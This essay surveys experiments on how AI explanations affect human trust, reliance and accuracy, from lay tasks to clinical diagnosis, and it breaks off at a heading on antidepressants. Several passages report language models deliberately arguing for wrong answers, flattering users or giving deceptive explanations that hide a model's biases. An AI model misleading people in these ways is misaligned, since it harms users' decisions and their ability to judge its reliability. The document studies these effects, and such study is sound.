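A caseworker might paste a fraud alert into a chatbot and ask why the claim is suspicious. This gives the chatbot an answer to justify before it has assessed the claim. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (Ajwani et al., 2024) examines what happens when the supplied answer is wrong. People rated how convinced they were of a wrong answer to a common-sense question before and after reading a language model's explanation of it. Explanations from three commercial models all made the wrong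 answers significantly more convincing.

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, compared the effect of explanations on right and wrong answers. They took the right answer and one wrong answer to each of 100 multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and had GPT-4o write an argument for and an argument against each answer. One question asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The argument for the right answer, "bedroom", was that a bedroom is private and quiet, and the argument against it was that many people share one.

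Five people saw each answer with an argument and rated the answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The researchers compared these ratings with those from an earlier study, in which other people rated the same answers without any argument.

| Questions | Argument shown | Right answer | Wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations | None | 4.10 | 2.34 | 1.76 |
| Social situations | For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 |
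| General common sense | None | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
| General common sense | For the answer | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |

Supporting arguments raised the ratings of wrong answers and lowered those of right ones, shrinking the gap between them by more than 40%. Palta and colleagues suggest that the surprising drop for right answers occurs because people normally say no more than they need to, so a reader who sees someone defend an obvious answer may start to doubt it. Arguments against an answer had a larger effect, cutting the ratings of right answers by more than a full point.

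Nobody in this experiment needed training to know the answers. The arguments introduced no new evidence and only described circumstances in which an answer would be more or less likely. A doctor reading a rationale for an unusual diagnosis could be in a similar position, because she can nearly always imagine a patient for whom the diagnosis would be correct.

An argument's length was only weakly related to how far it moved the ratings, possibly because the arguments were similar in length. Length did matter in the experiments in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues, 2025), which compared people's confidence in a language model's answers with the model's internal confidence. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were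 no better.

In the same experiments, the researchers also adjusted the explanations so that their wording reflected the model's internal confidence. People's confidence then came closer to the model's, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So wording can inform users if it varies with how likely the answer is to be right.

### Plain and persuasive wording

People might find an explanation convincing and still decide as they would have without it, so Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) recorded people's decisions in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They recruited 320 people online. Half used census records to judge whether a person earned more than $108,000 a year (equivalent to roughly $50,000 in 1994), and the other half judged whether a secondary-school student would pass a course. Everyone saw a table of facts about the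 person and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 67% to 69% of the time for students and 72% to 76% for incomes.

Within each half, a quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The others also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. One census record described a 28-year-old manager who worked 28 hours a week and had large capital gains. The neutral explanation listed her occupation, degree and investments as reasons to expect a high income. The extremely persuasive one called her "a beacon of success and prosperity in the land of opportunity". Explanations in the three styles had similar average lengths, and all of them argued for the prediction GPT-4o had made.

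Each participant judged 20 people after six practice cases. The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that more persuasive wording would increase reliance and reduce accuracy, but neither happened. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions, and only the neutral explanations raised reliance significantly above the level with a prediction alone. The increase with the persuasive style was not significant, and reliance declined with the extreme style, perhaps because participants found it unconvincing. A hospital therefore can't prevent overreliance just by removing florid language from its explanations, since the plainest wording had the clearest effect on reliance.

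People followed a mostly correct model more often without becoming more accurate, even though an equal rise in reliance on its right and wrong predictions would have improved their accuracy. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and an explanation makes people five percentage points more likely to follow it, whether it is right or wrong. They gain 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 points of accuracy from following more right predictions and lose 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points from following more wrong ones, a net gain of two points. For this model's users to stay equally accurate, their reliance on wrong predictions would have to rise more than twice as much as their reliance on right ones.

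An analysis that Marusich and colleagues had not planned in advance partly supports this. When participants saw only a prediction, they followed right predictions noticeably more often than wrong ones. Adding explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions as much as on right ones, and in some cases more. This suggests that the explanations made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, but a new experiment would need to confirm it. The original experiment could also have missed a small gain in accuracy, because a difference of two points is hard to detect with 80 people in each condition.

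The persuasive styles had no visible advantage on other measures. Participants took much longer to decide after reading the extreme explanations, even though the timer started only after the full text had appeared. Of those who read either persuasive style, 23% were more accurate than the AI, compared with 30% of those who saw only its prediction and 31% of those who read neutral explanations. These differences could easily be due to chance. People's confidence tracked their accuracy about equally well in every condition.

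The participants were not specialists. They learned after each decision whether they had been right, which gave them a better chance to spot an unreliable model than most professionals get. GPT-4o wrote the explanations in March 2025, so they are old by language-model standards. The researchers later gave the same prompts to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the three styles of explanation differed from one another in broadly similar ways. They did not test the newer explanations on people.

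### Deliberately misleading explanations

Someone who controls the explanations could also use them to make people accept false predictions. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry et al., 2024) reports a preregistered experiment with 1,192 participants, in which an AI system's false classification was more persuasive with a deceptive explanation than without one. Deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones. This may be because a deceptive explanation can use whatever sounds best, while an honest one has to work with the facts, which may be complicated.

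Domain experts can be misled too. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) used misleading explanations to make experts trust a model they had reason to distrust. Their main point is that an explanation can closely match a model's outputs and still hide its biases. In a hypothetical case, a lender's model relies heavily on postcode, and people in poorer districts tend to have lower incomes and more debt. An explanation that mentions only income and debt might fit nearly every decision, and a loan officer would find it reasonable.

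In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) measured trust in misleading explanations from a language model. They showed 205 people 40 exam-style questions, each with an AI's answer and an explanation. Ten answers were right and had valid explanations, while 30 were wrong and had misleading ones. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what their rating was based on.

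Participants said they had relied on the explanation in about 65% of cases. In these cases, their average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could be due to chance. When they relied on their own knowledge instead, the averages were 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

The near-equal figures are less alarming than they look. Participants who spotted a mistake would probably cite their own knowledge as the reason, so the cases where people relied on the explanation leave out many of the errors they caught. Across all cases, people rated right answers a little under 0.4 points higher than wrong ones. The experiment also can't show how much of the trust in wrong answers came from the explanations, because nobody saw a wrong answer without an explanation.

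Trust varied considerably with the subject of the question.

| Subject | Wrong answer, misleading explanation | Right answer, valid explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |

In medicine and business, people trusted wrong answers more than right ones. They also trusted wrong answers slightly more on hard questions, but on easy questions they rated them 1.3 points lower than right ones. Both results are consistent with people relying on the explanation when they can't judge the answer themselves. The participants were not doctors, so the medical results apply better to patients than to clinicians. But a doctor facing a rare disease may have as little to check the explanation against.

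Citations and statistics raised trust in nearly every subject area, and formal proofs did about as well in mathematics. A neutral tone generally worked better than flattery or sympathy, which fits the finding that plain explanations increased reliance most in the income and exam tasks. A citation should make an explanation easier to verify, but it protects only users who look it up. Fan and colleagues therefore suggest that software check every cited source or figure and mark the ones it can't confirm.

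Some users distinguished right answers from wrong ones much less than others did. People with little or no college education trusted right answers 0.19 points more than wrong ones, while those with degrees trusted them between 0.5 and 0.6 points more. The difference was 0.14 points among 18- to 24-year-olds, which could be due to chance, and 1.07 among people aged 65 and over, though few of them took part.

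Fan and colleagues also count people who already trusted AI strongly among the most vulnerable, because they rated wrong answers higher than anyone else did. But this group rated right answers higher still, at 5.78 compared with 4.61 for wrong ones, a larger difference than in any other group by initial trust. If they acted on their ratings, they might accept many wrong answers, but a general warning to trust AI less would make them reject more right ones too.

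### An assistant that is always wrong

Fan and colleagues measured trust but not reliance. Jones, Wong and colleagues measured both in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Participants answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with a language model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for each time, whether right or wrong. In the first four discussions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

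In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each discussion. Those with the always-wrong assistant rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, but they still adopted its answer to the final question 61% of the time, even though they knew its previous four answers were wrong. Guessing explains some of this, because they had been very unsure about that question, but the researchers estimated that only about 40% would have switched by chance.

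The students could tell that the assistant was often wrong, but not why. They thought it was about as likely to be making honest mistakes as deliberately deceiving them, although the researchers had instructed it to mislead them. A user who notices a wrong explanation may therefore treat it as an isolated mistake when someone has actually interfered with the system.

In the second experiment, students did not learn the correct answers. The always-wrong assistant now persuaded 89% of them on the final question, and the always-right one persuaded 90%. Students rated the always-right assistant as making fewer errors, so they had noticed some difference between the two, but this had no effect on their final decisions.

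The third experiment comes closest to testing explanations. Some of its 420 students discussed each question with the assistant as before, while others saw only a one-line message naming an answer. The final question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Students gave up their correct answer in 42% of the conversations and after 17% of the one-line messages. Conversation, including the assistant's arguments, therefore more than doubled overreliance among students who had been confident and right.

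But conversation also helped people recognise true answers. The researchers looked at cases from the first four questions where a student disagreed with the assistant and was not told the correct answer.

| What the student saw | Accepted when the assistant was right | Accepted when it was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 25% | 32% | −0.21 | 0.57 |
| Conversation | 81% | 48% | 0.93 | −0.41 |

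Under signal detection theory, these percentages show a large shift toward acceptance and a clear improvement in discriminability. Since both can happen at once, higher acceptance alone doesn't prove that an argument was uninformative. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the analysis was unplanned and different students used the always-right and always-wrong assistants.

The advantage for true answers also depended on what people already believed. Across all four experiments, when participants were 90% confident in the opposite answer, the assistants were about 17 percentage points more persuasive arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. People who were confident and right had some basis for resisting a false argument. At 50% confidence, the advantage was about one point, so unsure participants accepted true and false arguments at about the same rate. Users are most likely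 to ask for help when they are unsure, which is when true arguments had the smallest advantage over false ones.

Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the conversational feature most consistently associated with successful persuasion. It predicted success even when they considered only the assistant's opening message and controlled for what the participant had said first. This seems to conflict with Fan and colleagues' finding that people trusted flattering explanations less. However, Fan and colleagues varied the style of a single written explanation, while Jones and colleagues observed flattery in conversations without assigning it at random. The assistant may have used more flattery with people who were already easier to persuade.

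Students who considered themselves knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly at the start but were no harder to persuade. People who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly more resistant. Very few participants rated their expertise as advanced, so these results don't show how an experienced doctor would respond.

Learning the correct answers made the biggest difference. In the third experiment, with this feedback, only 21% of students gave up their confident, correct answers after advice from the always-wrong assistant, compared with 67% for an assistant that had been right until then. Without feedback, the figures were 48% and 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. Feedback in professional work is usually slower and less complete than in these experiments. Blood cultures can take days, and some patients with sepsis have negative cultures.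 A loan may take years to default, and a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

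## Experiments with non-specialist users

The students who rated an always-wrong assistant as unreliable took its answer anyway, so questionnaires can be misleading about reliance. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a sentiment classifier, which labels text as positive or negative, would respond. Explanations changed how predictable the classifier felt, but not how often people predicted it correctly. Higher trust was associated with fewer correct predictions. Researchers therefore have to measure behavior to find out whether explanations help people judge predictions.

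### How researchers measure reliance

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves toward the model's answer. Suppose someone estimates that a flat will sell for $200,000, sees a model's estimate of $230,000, and settles on $220,000. Her weight of advice, with prices in thousands, is

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate) = (220 − 200) / (230 − 200) = 0.67

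A weight of 0 means she ignored the model, and a weight of 1 means she adopted its estimate. The weight doesn't show whether changing her estimate made it more accurate. If the flat sells for $230,000, the change has cut her error from $30,000 to $10,000, but if it sells for $190,000, the same change has raised her error from $10,000 to $30,000. Researchers studying trust calibration therefore have to compare the weights people give to good and bad advice.

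*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) uses two measures of how much people rely on a model's yes-or-no predictions. The agreement percentage is the share of all cases in which a person's final answer matches the model's. The switch percentage is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the model's answer. Suppose a woman judges 40 cases, agrees with the model from the start on 28, and switches to its answer on 3 of the other 12. Her switch percentage is only 25%. Her agreement percentage is 78% (31 of 40), which greatly overstates her dependence on the model because 28 of those 31 answers matched from the start.

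Neither measure accounts for whether the model was right. Suppose it was right on 30 of the 40 cases, and she ended up agreeing with 5 of the 10 wrong predictions and disagreeing with 4 of the 30 right ones. Her overreliance rate is then 50%, and her underreliance rate is 13%. The overreliance rate needs to be compared with chance, because someone who answered yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin would also agree with half of the wrong predictions. With four possible answers, random guessing would match only a quarter of them.

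In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) call measures of this kind outcome-graded and object that they depend on how a case happens to turn out. If a loan officer treats two identical applicants alike and only one repays, she counts as wrong about one of them. Fok and Weld prefer a strategy-graded standard, under which reliance is appropriate if the user follows the model when it can be expected to outperform her.

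They also show that people can have perfect outcome-graded reliance and still make poor decisions. In their example, a model identifies only 10% of images correctly, but two people can always tell when it is right, so they accept its answer in those cases and otherwise decide for themselves. If one is 80% accurate alone and the other 50%, their accuracy rises to only 82% and 55%.

### Why average accuracy can hide worse error detection

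In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations lead to complementary performance, in which a person and a model together are more accurate than either alone. In the earlier studies they reviewed, the model alone would have been more accurate than the two together. In the fake hotel review experiment, for example, people with the model were right 75% of the time and the model alone 87%, so following it more often would have helped them.

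Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. The model was right on 84% of the 50 reviews in each set and 65% of the 20 logic questions. Some participants worked alone, and others saw the model's answer and its confidence. The rest also saw an explanation, with highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions. Participants earned more for correct answers, but on the reviews they could not earn the bonus for high accuracy just by copying the model.

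On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. With the model's answer and confidence they reached 89%, which was better than either people or the model alone. When the software also highlighted the words behind the predicted answer, they reached 88%, which was not significantly different from the 89% without highlights. On the other two tasks, people using the model also did better than people or the model alone, and explanations again did not significantly improve accuracy.

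Explanations did change people's decisions. They tended to raise accuracy when the model was right, but on the beer reviews and logic questions they lowered it when the model was wrong. These two effects can cancel out, as an invented example with the same 84% model shows.

| | Correct when the model is right | Correct when the model is wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence | 94% | 60% | 89% |
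| With explanation added | 96% | 50% | 89% |

Right predictions outnumber wrong ones by about five to one, so a gain of two percentage points on the right ones offsets a loss of ten points on the wrong ones. With the explanations, people miss half of the model's errors instead of 40%, but the explanations look harmless if you read only the last column.

The book reviews were an exception. When the model was wrong, people were about 5% more accurate with an explanation of the predicted answer than with the model's confidence alone. Most people could spot the model's mistakes on these reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the model less after seeing it make obvious mistakes.

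On the beer reviews, 53% of participants found highlights chosen by a human expert useful, compared with 38% for the model's own, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. Few participants seem to have used explanations to check the model. Of 409 participants who described how they had worked, 138 mentioned using the explanations, but only 17 described using them to validate the model's reasoning. Another 29 used them to read faster.

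### Confidence scores and feature attributions

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy also compared explanations with confidence scores. In their first experiment, 72 people used census data to guess whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, each person judged 40 more, first alone and then with information from the model. For some participants, this information included a confidence score, such as the model being "correct 8 times out of 10" on similar people.

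Participants who saw the model's confidence scores switched to its answer much more often when the score was above 80%. Those who did not see the scores relied on the model about equally at every level of confidence. The scores therefore improved trust calibration but did not significantly improve accuracy. People working alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. Cases where the model had low confidence were also hard for people, so participants who doubted its answer often had no better one.

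In the second experiment, participants saw a feature attribution instead of a confidence score. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy expected that no single factor would stand out when the model was unsure, which would make people cautious. But people switched about as often at every level of model confidence, as had those who saw only the prediction, and their accuracy did not improve. Only nine people saw the attributions, and the researchers compared them with two groups of nine from the first experiment. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit, so it is weak evidence that attributions don't help.

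According to Fok and Weld's review, two other often-cited studies from this period also found no complementary performance. In 2021, Wang and Yin tested feature attributions on two tasks, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend and which type of forest covers a piece of land. In 2022, Kim and colleagues' HIVE study tested two ways of explaining image classifications, heatmaps and prototypes. Prototypes relate parts of the image to typical examples the model has learned. Fok and Weld cite HIVE as evidence that merely showing an explanation can increase trust in a recommendation.

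Some results for feature attributions are more positive. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, describe a later study by Wang and Yin on reoffending, which found that attributions could help people with some knowledge of the subject achieve several goals, including understanding the model, recognising its uncertainty and calibrating their trust. Some of the failures with non-specialists may therefore occur because they lack the knowledge to assess an explanation.

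### What later experiments change

Cau and Spano's experiment suggests that the kind of explanation matters. The 288 participants each decided on eight loan applications, either without a model, with its prediction alone, or with one of four kinds of explanation. Compared with the other conditions in which people had a model's help, counterfactuals improved accuracy but feature attributions did not, even though people found counterfactuals harder to understand. When the model was right, counterfactuals also increased reliance on it and reduced mental effort. Most earlier experiments had tested feature attributions, so their negative results may not apply to other kinds of explanation.

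*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that people were slightly more confident in their own decisions when they saw a model's predictions, but found no evidence that explanations increased their confidence further. Participants were more accurate on answers they were more confident in.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that explanations did not improve accuracy. Participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation. They were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the answer and 48.8% after seeing the explanation, although their confidence rose over the course of the experiment. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they could have done much better by always following it. Those who were more confident at the start were less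 likely to adopt an AI answer that contradicted their own.

This last result needs caution because the reported statistics imply only about 27 participants. The explanation also always came last, so the change in confidence may have come from spending longer on the question rather than from the explanation. But the lack of any gain in accuracy agrees with Bansal and colleagues' much larger experiment.

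*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a systematic review and meta-analysis, examines more broadly whether people and AI do better together. It distinguishes human augmentation, in which the pair does better than the person alone, from synergy, in which the pair does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. If a person scores 60%, a model 80% and the two together 75%, there is augmentation but no synergy. The paper found no synergy on average, with pairs doing worse than the better of their two members alone.

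That average does not measure the effect of explanations, because a pair may fall short of its better member with or without them. Measuring that effect requires comparing people who see a prediction and an explanation with people who see only the prediction. There are also exceptions to the average. In Bansal and colleagues' study, people working with the model outperformed both the model alone and people alone on all three tasks. The researchers had matched the model's accuracy to people's, which gave each a better chance of correcting the other.

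### When checking is easier than doing the task

The most carefully designed study with a favourable result is *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022). They argue that people weigh the effort of checking a prediction against what they expect to gain from it. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so people who wanted to avoid that effort had little reason to study the explanation. For instance, reading an AI's argument about a passage can take as long as answering the question oneself.

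The researchers tested this idea in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to decide which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The mazes were grids of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. In the first study, half the participants saw only the AI's suggested exit, and the other half also saw the path to it highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the path passed through a wall.

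People who saw only the AI's suggested exit overrelied on it more in the medium mazes than in the easy ones. Highlighting the path made no detectable difference in either. In the hard mazes, where following the path is much easier than searching for the exit, it reduced overreliance and also increased accuracy, although the researchers had not planned the accuracy analysis in advance.

The second study used the same mazes but made the explanation harder to follow. The software listed the steps in words, such as "left, up, right", and people had to trace them on the maze. On medium and hard mazes, these written explanations led to more overreliance than the highlighted path, and people did no better with them than with the suggested exit alone. Both explanations described the same route, so the difference must come from the presentation.

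In a small follow-up, the software coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong prediction. But the colouring requires software that can recognise an illegal step, and such software could reject the wrong answer without involving the user.

Overreliance also fell when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent, which fits the idea that people weigh effort against reward. If the AI is right 80% of the time, a person who always follows it earns on average 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents less per maze than someone who always finds the right exit. At one cent per correct answer, the difference is only 0.2 cents, which is hardly worth any effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a choice that designers can influence, not an unavoidable weakness of human thinking.

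The researchers made sure that every wrong prediction came with a visibly wrong path, so anyone who checked carefully would find the mistake. Real explanations usually don't show errors this reliably. The simple sepsis model's panels looked much the same for false alerts as for correct ones.

### Do explanations help only by making answers verifiable?

The maze studies fit well with Fok and Weld's rule that explanations help to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Fok and Weld compare the maze to NP-complete problems, for which a proposed solution can be checked quickly but no known method finds one quickly in every case. When the AI does the search, the person only has to check its answer and solve the cases where the check fails. This can produce complementary performance even if the AI is less accurate than the person.

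Explanations in the same format can differ in whether they allow such a check. If the question is where Einstein was born, and the AI highlights a sentence in a reliable encyclopedia that says he was born in Ulm, that sentence confirms the answer. But if the AI calls a film review positive and highlights a sentence praising the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest of the review, which may end by calling the film terrible.

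Some explanations allow only part of the check. If the path shown crosses a wall, that path is wrong, but the maze may still have an exit. Similarly, finding two claims for one invoice confirms a duplication, but finding no duplicate doesn't clear the claim. Fok and Weld also imagine a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the closest one. They expect that showing only the shortest path to the recommended exit wouldn't help much, because people would still have to find the shortest paths to the other two, but that showing all three paths would help.

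Fok and Weld give two reasons why feature attributions rarely help people catch errors, both of which occurred in the sepsis alerts. The model may be wrong for a reason that looks sensible, as with the seizure, or right for one that looks odd, as with the hour of the blood test. In the second case, even a user who doesn't reject the correct answer still has to solve the problem from scratch. They also consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision, as it was for the positive blood culture, which the doctor could confirm in the notes.

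To support the rule, they reviewed 29 results from published experiments. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five, and all five showed complementary performance. The tasks in those five were mazes, trivia and other questions with definite answers. They judged that the explanation did not allow verification in the other 24. Of these, 21 showed no complementary performance, and three were unclear because people did as well with the AI's answer and confidence alone. Two of the unclear results come from Bansal and colleagues.

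The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Fok and Weld judged verifiability after the studies' results had appeared. A reviewer who knows that an explanation worked may be more likely to call it verifiable. The tasks also differed in other ways. Many of the 21 failures involved predicting income, reoffending or loan repayment, and nothing shown at the time of the decision can prove that a borrower will repay. A stronger test would have independent judges rate verifiability before the experiment.

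Vasconcelos and colleagues' studies come closer to that test because the mazes stayed the same while the explanations changed. They support a narrower version of the rule, in which an explanation has to make checking possible and also make it take much less effort than the alternatives. The highlighted path allowed verification on easy mazes too, but had no detectable effect there because people could already solve those mazes with little effort. The written directions also allowed verification in principle, but checking them took too much work. Fok and Weld recognise that effort matters when they say that highlighting 90% of a path might still reduce it enough to help.

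Leichtmann and colleagues (2024) found that explanations improved people's decisions about picking mushrooms. Verification might help in this kind of task because a mushroom is already edible or poisonous when the picker looks at it, and she can check the mushroom for any feature the explanation mentions. How much she can conclude from this check depends on her knowledge, since a poisonous species may share most of its visible features with an edible one.

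Cau and Spano's loan experiment is harder to reconcile with the rule. A counterfactual may show that the model would have refused an applicant with a slightly lower income, but a user can't verify from this that the applicant will repay. People were still more accurate with counterfactuals. In Chen, Liao and colleagues' small study, participants did better than the model when similar past cases showed them where it had been wrong. These results suggest that explanations can sometimes help by indicating how far to trust a prediction, as Guo and colleagues argued. Fok and Weld accept that an explanation may occasionally expose an obvious fault, such as a cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung, but they consider this too rare to rely on.

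### Do long series of tasks cause overreliance?

Most of these experiments had participants judge many similar cases in one sitting. Bansal and colleagues' participants judged 50 reviews, and Wang and Yin's judged 32 cases per task. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023) suspected, in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, that people get tired or careless during such a series and that researchers mistake this for a general tendency to overrely on AI.

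In one study, 47 people identified the professions described in 50 short biographies, with help from a model that was right 80% of the time. Some did all 50 in one session, while others did ten sessions of five on their phones, at least an hour apart. Within each group, some participants saw the words behind each prediction highlighted. Every block of five contained one wrong prediction, so the researchers could track overreliance from beginning to end.

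Among people who did everything in one session, overreliance rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or about 13 points between the first block and the last. They also spent less time on each biography as they went on. This supports the suspicion, but the short sessions did not have the expected effect. Overreliance rose at a similar rate among people with short sessions and explanations. It fell slightly only in the group with short sessions and no explanations, but each group had about a dozen people, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

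Zhang, Tong and colleagues regard the question as open. People may come to trust a model more over time, however the work is divided. The short sessions may also not have made the task less tiring, since participants complained about the number of sessions. Growing carelessness during a long experiment may be realistic for a fraud reviewer who works through alerts all day, but less so for a doctor who sees an occasional sepsis alert.

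The choice of cases is another reason not to apply laboratory rates directly to real work. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy included more cases on which their model was unsure, which reduced its accuracy from 84% to 75%. Bansal and colleagues removed ambiguous reviews so that every answer was clearly right or wrong. Such choices make it easier to compare people with and without explanations, but they also change how many model errors people see and how hard those errors are to spot.

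The participants also had little at stake. In the maze study, a 50-cent bonus was enough to reduce overreliance. A professional whose mistake could harm a patient or deny someone credit has a stronger reason to check the model's prediction, but may have less time. Bansal and colleagues caution that their results may not generalise to experts in high-stakes fields such as medical diagnosis, where users may know enough to recognise errors that a member of the public would miss.

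## Experiments with clinicians and other professionals

Professional training ought to help with the plausibility check, because a trained person knows which reasons make sense. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a large study, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, of 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in the United States. Each read nine short case histories of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly can't keep up with the body's needs. The cases included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians then judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term narrowing of the airways), answering separately for each condition.

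The clinicians judged two patients without AI, six with a model's predictions, and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. A random half of them also saw a heatmap with each prediction. Some predictions came from a standard model, and others from models researchers had deliberately biased. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

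Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The Hospitalist reports the change from that baseline in each condition, given here in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 | 1.5 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 | 2.2 |

Clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 points when they saw a biased model's predictions alone, and by 9.1 points when they also saw heatmaps explaining the predictions. The heatmaps therefore recovered at most about a fifth of the lost accuracy, and the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the loss without heatmaps came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed diseases their patients didn't have.

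In the experiment with stamped hand X-rays, heatmaps often failed to reveal what the model relied on. In the experiment by Jabbour's team, the explanations showed the model's fault, but the clinicians still followed the model. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had thought these explanations were obvious and had expected clinicians to notice that the model wasn't working properly.

One possible reason is that a clinician who sees a highlighted collarbone has to infer that the model is responding to age, or at least decide that colour outside the lungs is a reason for suspicion. She might instead blame an imprecise heatmap, and she would often be right, since Saporta and colleagues found heatmaps in the wrong place even when the model was correct. The participants were also younger than average, answered a web survey and were not imaging specialists. Radiologists might have learned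 more from the same heatmaps.

### What an explanation adds to a prediction

Three smaller studies also measured how much predictions helped clinicians and how much more explanations helped. One is the trial in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a review of 51 studies, reports its accuracy figures. For *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. For *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked eight clinicians in China to set insulin doses for 40 hospital patients.

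| Task and measure | Alone | With prediction | With explanation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure, correct diagnoses (standard model) | 73% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Brain tumours, correct grades | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Age of fetus, average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Insulin dose, average error | 1.14 units | 1.01 units | 0.89 units |

The change from the third column to the fourth was not statistically significant in the three smaller studies, but results improved in all four rows, so explanations may have a small real benefit when the model is usually right. Such a benefit would not show that clinicians use explanations to catch errors. The fetal age model had an average error of only 9.4 days on its own, so anything that moved the sonographers closer to its estimates would usually have made them more accurate.

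Nicolson and colleagues tested an explanation based on similar past cases. The model uses heatmaps to show which parts of a new ultrasound image match parts of its training images. A sonographer can then see, for example, that the fetus resembles one of 30 weeks in the training images. Each participant estimated gestational age from 65 images without the model, then with its estimates, and finally with both its estimates and explanations.

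Ten participants are too few to show whether the final 1.4-day improvement was real. The difference was so small relative to the variation between participants that an experiment with two separate groups would need more than 200 people in each to detect it reliably. The statistical test also treated the stages as if different people had taken part in each, which made it less sensitive than comparing each sonographer with her own earlier results. But the explanations always came last, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

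The task was also unfamiliar, because sonographers normally estimate a fetus's age by measuring it, and here they had to judge by eye. The study is therefore a weaker test of expertise than one would expect from the participants' job titles, and the unfamiliar task may have made them more willing to defer to the model.

He and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion than their results support. Clinicians who saw both the recommended dose and the explanation did significantly better than they had alone, while those who saw only the dose did not. He and colleagues suggest that explanations may therefore be indispensable in some settings. But the recommended dose reduced the average error by 0.13 units, and the explanation reduced it by another 0.12. The two reductions were about the same size, and neither was significant by itself. The explanation did clearly raise confidence, from 7.8 to 8.5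 on a ten-point scale.

### Wrong recommendations for antidepressants

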